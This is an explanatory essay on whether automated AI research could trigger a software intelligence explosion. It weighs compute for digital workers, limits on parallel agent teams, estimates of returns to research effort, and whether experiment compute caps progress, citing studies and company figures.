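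If OpenAI had set aside 6% of its chips for AI researchers at the end of 2025, it could have run about 1.5 million digital workers at Epoch AI's ratio, about a fifth of the headline figure. If human-level research actually took 100 times as much compute, the same chips would support only 15,000. A range of 15,000 to 1.5 million is more realistic for a single company than estimates that assume it uses all of its inference chips.

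The supply of chips is growing quickly, and the leading developers can also take over chips that others use now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together used less than half. The rest ran things such as social media recommendations, image generators and smaller companies' models.

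This spare capacity won't last if the leaders keep growing faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the industry could make chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks sustaining the leaders' fourfold growth beyond that point would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

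Until then, the number of AI workers that the available computers could run will keep growing even without better software. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the data centres companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. This is a minimum for the whole company because it excludes any agents on other platforms.

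Agents and digital workers are different units, because an agent runs day and night and may write faster than a person thinks. If each of the 30,000 agents wrote 50 tokens a second continuously, they would produce about 130 billion tokens a day. That equals 16,000 to 160,000 digital workers under Epoch AI's conversion from timed software tasks. The real figure is probably lower, because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run. Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these all came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about once every 80 seconds.

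By comparison, 6% of the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have run about a million digital workers at Epoch AI's ratio, and the company has bought much more computing power since. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. So the number of agents at work seems to be far below what the chips could support.

Customer demand explains some of the gap, because Anthropic earns money from the chips that serve customers. The agents also need human supervision. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't working fully autonomously in any of the research it measured, so people still have to decide what thousands of agents should do and judge how well they did it. A company that has to supervise its agents this closely may have little use for a million more, even if it has the chips to run them.

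## Whether a million copies do a million researchers' work

A developer with enough chips to run a million copies gets a million researchers' worth of discoveries only if each copy finds something the others would have missed. The duplication exponent, λ, accounts for some overlap, but its estimates come from human research, and people differ from one another more than copies of one model do. Some research also has to wait for earlier results, no matter how many copies are available.

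### Copies with the same blind spots

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), the head of economics at Epoch AI, contrasts research with manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but a second team that designs the same robot as the first adds nothing, because anyone can reuse the first team's design. Doubling research effort therefore speeds up discovery only if researchers can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

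Copies of one AI model are especially likely to repeat each other's work, because they learned from the same data. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Suppose ten researchers each have an even chance of overlooking a promising idea. If they err independently, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. Ten copies with the same blind spot will all miss it half the time.

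Copies don't behave identically, though, because a model chooses its words partly at random. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this variation helps. They gave about 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for GPUs or writing proofs that a computer can check. The copies worked separately, and only the best result counted. Fifty copies achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that a hundred achieved.

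Simple statistics explains most of this. If results follow a bell curve and *N* copies try the same problem independently, the best result is about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average when *N* is large. More exactly, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9, so using ten thousand times as many copies less than doubles the lead. Real results often don't follow a bell curve, but for 9 of the 12 tasks the formula correctly predicted whether small teams or separate copies would do better.

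### Many weak researchers or one strong one

The standard model adds up all research effort into one total, so a weak researcher counts as a small fraction of a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his own model treats the range of tasks AI can do separately from the amount of work each chip supports.

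The objection matters most if the first AI researchers are mediocre. A developer whose AI matched Radford could copy it many times, and would then only have to worry that the copies would all have the same ideas.

Numbers can sometimes make up for talent. Wang and colleagues compared teams of ten Qwen copies with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the Qwen teams got a better result on four of eight tasks. But every task was scored automatically, so nobody had to recognise the best of many answers. A crowd of students would do much better against Radford if a computer could immediately identify their good ideas.

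METR (2026) proposes measuring this trade-off with an "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement there takes very roughly $2,500 worth of human labour. If agents were cheaper than people for the first few improvements but more expensive after that, buying more of them would be a poor substitute for good researchers.

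### A ceiling on parallel work

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, and they probably need several rounds of this. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) similarly argues that money speeds up a large research project much more easily when people can try several approaches at once than when each sub-problem depends on the previous one.

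The standard model leaves this out. In the model, extra researchers always speed up progress, though by less when λ is low. Even at the λ of 0.17 that Aschenbrenner's estimate implies, each millionfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times faster. With enough researchers, the model allows any amount of progress in any amount of time, even ten minutes.

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind his article, Trammell adds "parallelization technology", which is anything that helps researchers divide work, do it at the same time, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples would include software that lets AI agents work in teams and a factory simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once without stopping the factory. Effective research input then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel.

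A simple invented version shows the effect. Let *E* be the number of researchers and *P* the most researchers' worth of effort that current tools can use at once:

effective research input = *E* × *P* / (*E* + *P*)

The result is close to *E* when researchers are scarce and close to *P* when they are plentiful. The table shows the pace of discovery relative to the pace with 1,000 researchers, assuming that *P* is 10,000, λ is 0.5 and software quality hasn't yet changed.

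| Researchers | Standard model | With a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | 3.3 |

A hundredfold increase in labour makes discovery ten times faster in the standard model. With the ceiling, which is just above 3.3 times, it makes discovery only 3.2 times faster. At 100,000 researchers, doubling the workforce again would raise the pace by 2%, while doubling *P* would raise it by 35%.

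Better tools can raise the ceiling, so the ceiling won't necessarily prevent an explosion. Trammell finds that the standard result still holds if parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows. If it improves more slowly, a slower explosion may still happen. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

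In the invented version, suppose *P* grows in proportion to *A*<sup>*q*</sup>, where *A* is software quality. After full automation, the workforce grows in proportion to *A*. If *q* is below 1, the workforce eventually outgrows the tools, and the growth rate of software quality scales as *A*<sup>*q*λ−β</sup> instead of *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Progress keeps accelerating only if *q* × *r* is above 1, where *r* is the returns to research effort. With an *r* of 2, *q* would have to be above 0.5, and with an *r* of 1.2, above 0.83.

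If past data put *r* below 1, software alone won't produce an explosion in either model, but if they put it above 1, we still need to know *q*. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been a more important limit than a shortage of ways to use them. If he's right, past growth is weak evidence about *q*.

Trammell thinks automating research will probably still produce an explosion, and he doesn't claim that the ceiling will delay it. His article doesn't estimate where the ceiling is. If today's tools could already make good use of ten million AI researchers, the ceiling would hardly affect the early part of an explosion. If they could use only ten thousand, most of the workforce that Epoch AI calculated would add very little.

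### Experiments with up to 1,024 agents

Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Several experiments from 2026 come close to this, though mostly on programming tasks.

The largest is *Agensh*, in which Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research had teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours. The agents chose their own tasks, shared their findings and merged their code. One agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. On pandoc, which converts documents between formats, the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

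Extra agents may have got in each other's way, but the remaining tests may also have been harder to pass, and these scores don't separate the two effects. The time a team needs to reach a fixed score is a better measure of pace. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check. A team of 32 took an hour, and a team of 8 took an hour and a half. So sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, though this is imprecise because the scores were checked only every half hour.

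Wang and colleagues found that teams of agents can also become too large. The agents shared a forum where they posted what they had tried and how well it worked. On all four tasks where the researchers tested very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Sharing helps a small team because good ideas spread, but in a large team it leads everyone to the same idea. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. The results for large teams come from only one to five runs at each size. The forum's index also showed those teams only the newest and unread posts, so better forum software might have helped.

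Coordination also takes time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a company with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. On long tasks, agents spent 12% of their working time coordinating when there was one specialist and 30% when there were eight. The amount of code grew roughly as *N*<sup>0.41</sup>, where *N* is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed answer or specification. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and leaving the chief executive out of *N* makes the exponents look lower than they are. Still, the difference between the two kinds of task suggests that open-ended research may benefit more from extra workers than most programming tests do.

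Training mattered too. Two models that hadn't trained with the same team software each scored lower with it than without it on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This supports Trammell's view that the number of useful copies depends on technology that developers can improve.

The evidence from research tasks is thinner and less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel. The four agents raised the average best score by 21% on one programming task, but brought no gain in improving the training of a small language model. In *AI-Supervisor* (2026), agents looked for gaps in existing research on ten tasks, and the average rating of the gaps was highest with three agents. The best gap was rated 4.1 with one agent and 4.0 with seven. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes the performance of AI research agents with a formula in which extra agents and extra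 time both bring diminishing returns. However, its designers required that shape, so the formula is weak evidence for a ceiling.

Adding agents helps more clearly when each one has its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents improved the software that controls robots, and adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time they needed to find a reliable method. But each added agent came with another robot, whereas the workforce in a software intelligence explosion would have to share a fixed number of chips.

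OpenAI has used far larger teams. According to Zarov and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that wrote OpenAI's final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. We can't tell how much the other 9,000 contributed without a comparison with a team of 1,000.

### Speed, sharing and variety

A developer can also use its chips to run fewer but faster copies, up to thirty times as fast in Dean's example. At that speed, a chain of reasoning that took a slow copy a month would take a day. Faster copies therefore shorten reasoning that has to be done in sequence, but they don't make a training run or a physical test finish any sooner.

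Faster copies are also useful only if they keep making progress. Doubling an agent's speed is much like giving it twice as long, except that it still has to wait for programs to run. On one machine learning task, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to only 52.7 after twelve. A team of two working for six hours raised the average by 5.4 points. This result comes from one task and a small model, and a better researcher might have used the extra time well. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* found that agents' progress flattened during long sessions, and that a team whose agents periodically forgot their earlier work finished 15% ahead of parallel agents on one task.

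Copies can share code, results and everything another copy has just read. Sharing can reduce duplication, because a copy can see which ideas have already failed, but it can also increase it, as when the large teams with a forum converged on one solution. When steps must be done in order, sharing removes only the delay between them, since every copy can start from a new result immediately.

Variety helps with that, and developers can create it by giving copies different instructions, roles or further training. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with shared notes and specialised research roles produced GPU code with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than the code of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than that of agents that shared notes but had no special roles. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones, although today they are much less so. But variety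 does not help with a step of the research that can't begin until an earlier one is finished.

New copies also need no hiring or years of teaching, which Trammell thinks could bring a big one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. This doesn't help when research steps must happen in order, and it prevents duplication only if someone can find different work for the new copies. More intelligent copies might help with both problems, because a researcher with better judgement can skip experiments that a weaker one would need, but that gain comes from talent rather than the number of copies.

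A developer can avoid some duplication by giving its copies different problems. Most of the experiments above put every agent on one task, but an AI company has many separate questions about data, training methods and the use of its chips. If it had 10,000 questions, a million copies could work on them in teams of 100. The ceiling for AI research as a whole, which none of these experiments measures, may therefore be much higher than the ceiling for a single task.

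## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows

Even if every AI researcher had something useful to do, each improvement would tend to be harder to find than the last, as it already is for human researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this in a range of industries, products and firms. They split growth into the effective number of researchers and research productivity, the growth each researcher brings about. In every case, the number of researchers was rising and research productivity was falling.

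Their best-known example is Moore's law, which Thorstad also uses. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips has fallen by about 95%.

The chip industry's growing need for researchers was spread over about 21 doublings of chip capacity, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If AI researchers were improving their own software at fixed computing power, each doubling of efficiency would give them 100% more researchers. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen even if ideas got harder to find much faster than they did in the chip industry.

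The returns to research effort, *r*, express the same comparison. To keep technology doubling at a steady pace, each doubling needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as many researchers as the last.

| Example | *r* | Researchers needed, compared with the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.32 | 8.7 times as many |
| Break-even for AI software | 1 | 2 times as many |
| Image recognition software | 1.4 | 1.6 times as many |
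| Computer chips | 5 | 1.15 times as many |

The figure for chips is too high to use as a guide to software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. In a software intelligence explosion, only the labour would grow. Forethought adjusts the chip figure for this by assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of what goes into chip research, which lowers *r* from about 5 to about 3.

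### Estimating *r* from past progress

Every estimate of *r* for AI is based on research done by humans. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when software improves at a steady pace. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort doubled every 12.5 months over that period, *r* would be about 1.4.

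That is Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition, with the number of researchers in the field standing in for research effort. Eth and Davidson of Forethought collected it along with estimates for other kinds of software:

| Software | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
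| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI, but its plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last estimate is the weakest. It compares a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and nearly half of the types of algorithm behind it had hardly improved.

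Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what such data miss. They thought that improvements made after the main training run and faster ways of running models might double *r*, and that new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess was 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because an explosion would have to happen without additional chips. These adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range extends proportionally as far below 1 as above it. Forethought cites a later estimate by Davidson and Houlden of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

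### Three fields of AI research

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, though Chan and colleagues say the measure was the number of authors. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models.

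For language models, the 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. At 0.38, each doubling would take six times as many researchers as the last and progress would soon fade, while at 2.71 each doubling would take only about 30% more.

The intervals are so wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not year-by-year measurements, so they had to assume that progress had been steady. They consider the evidence for this assumption weak, and think that models trained to reason at length may have sped progress up.

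Counting papers also misses work that spills over from other fields. For instance, language models use a technique inspired by computer vision, but the count for language models leaves out the vision researchers whose work inspired it. Including more academic research would probably show effort growing more slowly, which would raise *r*. But many of those papers are unrelated to language models, and some academic ideas may not work at the scale of the leading companies.

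### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues used these results to estimate how fast an explosion might be. The central estimates for the three fields average 1.40 for the duplication exponent, λ, and 1.01 for the difficulty exponent, β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 (2<sup>0.39</sup>) times as fast, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

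The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software alone doubles training efficiency. The first nine doublings would take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, or about 17 months in total. Over that time, software quality would rise about 500-fold on the same chips. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

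The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers replace thousands of people. Eth and Davidson guess that such a jump might shorten the first doubling to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, all nine doublings would take less than four months.

However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of them will repeat each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a combined analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, which suggests a λ below 1. Ho and Whitfill also call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They attribute the high estimate to limited data and hope that the ratio of the exponents is more reliable than either exponent alone.

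There is a good reason for that hope. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, their growth rates reveal the ratio, but many pairs of exponents have the same ratio. Lowering λ to 1 while leaving β at 1.01 would reduce *r* to 0.99 and end the acceleration, but the new pair would no longer fit the same growth rates. To keep the fit, β has to fall too. The table shows what happens if *r* stays at about 1.39:

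| λ | β | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Time | Improvement in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 9 | 17 months | 500-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 12 | 23 months | 4,000-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 24 | 44 months | 17-million-fold |

With a λ of 1, the result comes only six months later. With a λ of 0.5, it takes more than two years longer and requires an enormous improvement on the same chips. If software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching its limits, the pace would rise about 15-fold in the first case, 7-fold in the second and less than 3-fold in the third. An *r* above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a dramatic explosion.

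### Progress that came with more chips

All these estimates come from a period when AI developers were rapidly adding computing power. If the extra chips caused some of the progress, *r* would be lower in an explosion with a fixed number of chips.

Some methods are much more useful at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and others, 2025), which puts the yearly improvement in pre-training at 2.5-fold for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

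If the same research effort had produced 1.5-fold progress instead of 2.5-fold, *r* would be less than half as high, and an estimate of 1.9 would drop to about 0.84. That probably exaggerates the problem, because an explosion would happen at a large scale, even if the scale stopped growing. But Eth and Davidson point out that researchers may have been making the easiest discoveries at each new scale. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would have no new scales to work at.

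Chips also contribute to research by running experiments. Ho and Whitfill allowed for this in a second estimate, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill estimated that computing power accounted for two-thirds of research spending and staff for the rest. Weighting the two growth rates by these shares gives growth in total research effort of about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year, which makes *r* just under 1.

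This *r* applies when labour and computing power grow together. If only the number of AI workers grows, doubling it multiplies research effort by only 2<sup>1/3</sup>, a 26% increase, under the Cobb–Douglas assumption. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide *r* by three. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, too low for an explosion. Only the top of the interval for language models, 1.07, stays above 1.

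The correction is as uncertain as the assumption behind it. If research can't progress without more experiments, fixed computing power would prevent an explosion whatever the value of *r*. If AI researchers found ways to learn much more from each experiment, dividing by three would lower *r* too much. Eth and Davidson's correction only halves *r*. An *r* of 2.5 would still be high enough for an explosion after being halved, but not after being divided by three.

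### Gains the estimates leave out

Other errors make *r* look too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, but developers also improve models afterwards through further training, better instructions and software that lets them use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in particular areas as much as increasing training computing power more than fivefold, and occasionally as much as increasing it about a hundredfold.

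Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly progress, and the ones that cover all of AI development are higher. The table combines them with Ho and Whitfill's estimate that research effort grew 3.2-fold a year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly efficiency gain | *r* | *r* divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.80 | 0.27 |
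| Pre-training, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| All of AI development | 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| All of AI development, later estimate | 10-fold | 2.00 | 0.67 |

This comparison is rough because the estimates cover different years and kinds of model, but the choice of efficiency estimate alone can move *r* from well below 1 to well above it. With the correction for fixed computing power, software would have to become roughly thirty times as efficient every year for *r* to reach 1, so even tenfold yearly progress isn't enough.

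The estimates also rely mostly on data about how much computing power it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much a finished model uses. In image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. For language models, Eth and Davidson report that training efficiency doubled about every eight months, while the amount of text of a given quality that a dollar could buy doubled about every 3.6 months. But the second figure partly reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so it doesn't show that running efficiency improved twice as fast as training efficiency.

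A company could also use better training methods to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. That might be worth more than extra copies. Ho and Whitfill point out, for example, that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. But they add that *r* might be lower if it measured progress in intelligence itself, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

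Eth and Davidson infer that an explosion is more likely if full automation comes soon, while many improvements are left to find, because *r* has to fall as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do. Economists first used the equation to describe economies where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, so nobody knows whether it still works when the research workforce grows a hundredfold in a few years.

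### Experiments to measure the returns

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. In one experiment, researchers could train models with older and newer methods, controlling which data each model gets, to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. If data explained most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would consider an intelligence explosion less likely, though AI might become good at filtering data and creating new problems to learn from.

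Another experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how many useful improvements they find. Companies normally give more chips to the people and projects they consider most promising, so without random assignment it would be hard to tell whether a team succeeded because of its chips, its talent or its choice of problem.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of research labour as well, using AI labour because human teams would be expensive. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but from people who make these decisions. Companies could also publish how much they spend on running AI for research, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this.

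Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed number of chips would limit them less. But checking this at the largest scale would take a training run as big as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford.

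## Whether experiments and training runs set the pace

An AI researcher usually tests a new idea by training one model with the change and another without it. Both runs need chips. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AI researchers might have to share the number of experiments that a few thousand people run today. Training a full-size model also takes months, no matter how many researchers there are.

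Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, sets out the objection that AI progress would slow down on a fixed supply of chips, then tries to answer it. According to the objection, researchers need experiments because theory alone can't show which changes to a model will help. They could learn more from each experiment for a while, but eventually they would reach a limit. Because ideas would keep getting harder to find, each improvement would then take more experiments than the last.

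### Thinkers and test benches

Suppose a company has ten engineers who think up changes to an engine and ten benches to test them on. It then hires ninety more engineers but buys no benches. If nobody can judge a change without a bench, the new engineers add nothing. But if engineers can calculate exactly how a change will perform, the company no longer needs the benches. Most research is somewhere in between, because extra researchers can discard weak ideas early or try several changes in one test.

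The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Jones and Tonetti applied to the tasks in an economy, also measures how well thinkers can replace benches. It is 0 in the first case and infinite in the second. For the cases in between, economists often use this formula:

*F* = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour and *F* is the research effort they produce together. All three start at 1, and the two halves give computing power and labour equal weight, as Forethought assumes. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If computing power stays at 1, research effort then can't rise above 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, however many researchers there are or however clever they are. The table shows research effort when labour grows and computing power doesn't.

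| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The value of σ makes little difference with ten times the labour, but with 100,000 times the labour, research could go twice as fast or hundreds of times as fast, depending on σ.

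Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how high the returns to research effort, *r*, must be for an explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, *r* must be above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1. That weight was a third in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, which is why they divided *r* by three. If σ is below 1, no *r* is high enough for endless acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that exception implausible, because it would mean a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion too.

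However, a σ slightly below 1 is less restrictive than it seems. At σ = 0.91, research effort could still rise a thousandfold before reaching the ceiling, and software might run into other limits first.

### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded as computing power got cheaper relative to staff. Suppose its relative price halves. If σ is 1, a company trying to keep its costs down buys twice as much computing power per employee, so the share of its budget spent on computing power stays the same. If σ is higher, the company buys more than twice as much, and that share rises. If σ is lower, the share falls.

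The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from GPU rental prices. The first calculation gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, a company buys six times as much computing power per employee when its relative price halves, so labour and computing power replace each other easily.

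The second calculation counts experiments instead of computing power. If a useful test takes 1% of the computing power of the largest training run, the test grows in proportion to that run. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of such a test rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, apparently because they couldn't do without it. This calculation put σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

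The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company can run stays constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Using the ratio also puts training computing power on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

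The first estimate depends heavily on the data and method used. It drops to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. It would mean a mild bottleneck, with a ceiling of roughly 300 times the starting pace if both inputs had equal weight. There is also a statistical reason to doubt the first calculation. If it were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

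Later work has done little to settle this. Ho and Whitfill had figures for OpenAI's spending, but they assumed a σ of 1 instead of estimating it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still cited the 2025 paper when they listed experiments as a possible bottleneck. Tadepalli acknowledges that a shortage of experiments could slow AI progress, but leaves it out of the model.

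### Whether small experiments are enough

Sceptics have often taken their value of σ from other industries. An estimate of about 0.7 for American factories would cap AI progress at about six times its current speed. The economic estimates known to Forethought run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

Forethought replies that these estimates come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. This weakens the objection but gives no reason to think σ is higher. Estimates that cover longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, but finding out which new way of working was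 better might also take experiments.

A more important reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers and experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, *K* and *L* both double, so *F* doubles whatever σ is. The condition for an explosion is again that *r* is above 1.

This works only if researchers can keep learning from models of the same ability. If the test models have to improve along with the best model, the advantage disappears, because better algorithms improve both. A test that used 1% of the computing power of the largest run before the improvement still uses 1% afterwards.

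Forethought notes that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer large experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. However, the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for the loss. The larger training runs may also have helped, since some methods work best at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of these methods may account for much of the measured improvement. If so, the past decade is weak evidence about what researchers could find with small experiments.

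In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Josephson writes that a key question is whether improvements found in small models carry over to large ones. If researchers could reliably predict the result of a large run from a test a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu note that a one-time gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It makes research faster, but then the number of experiments is fixed again. For progress to continue accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

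Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. The estimates from factories measure the effect of hiring more workers, but automated researchers might also become smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. That is a large effect, but it rests on only eight guesses, and the survey doesn't show what a further increase in ability would do.

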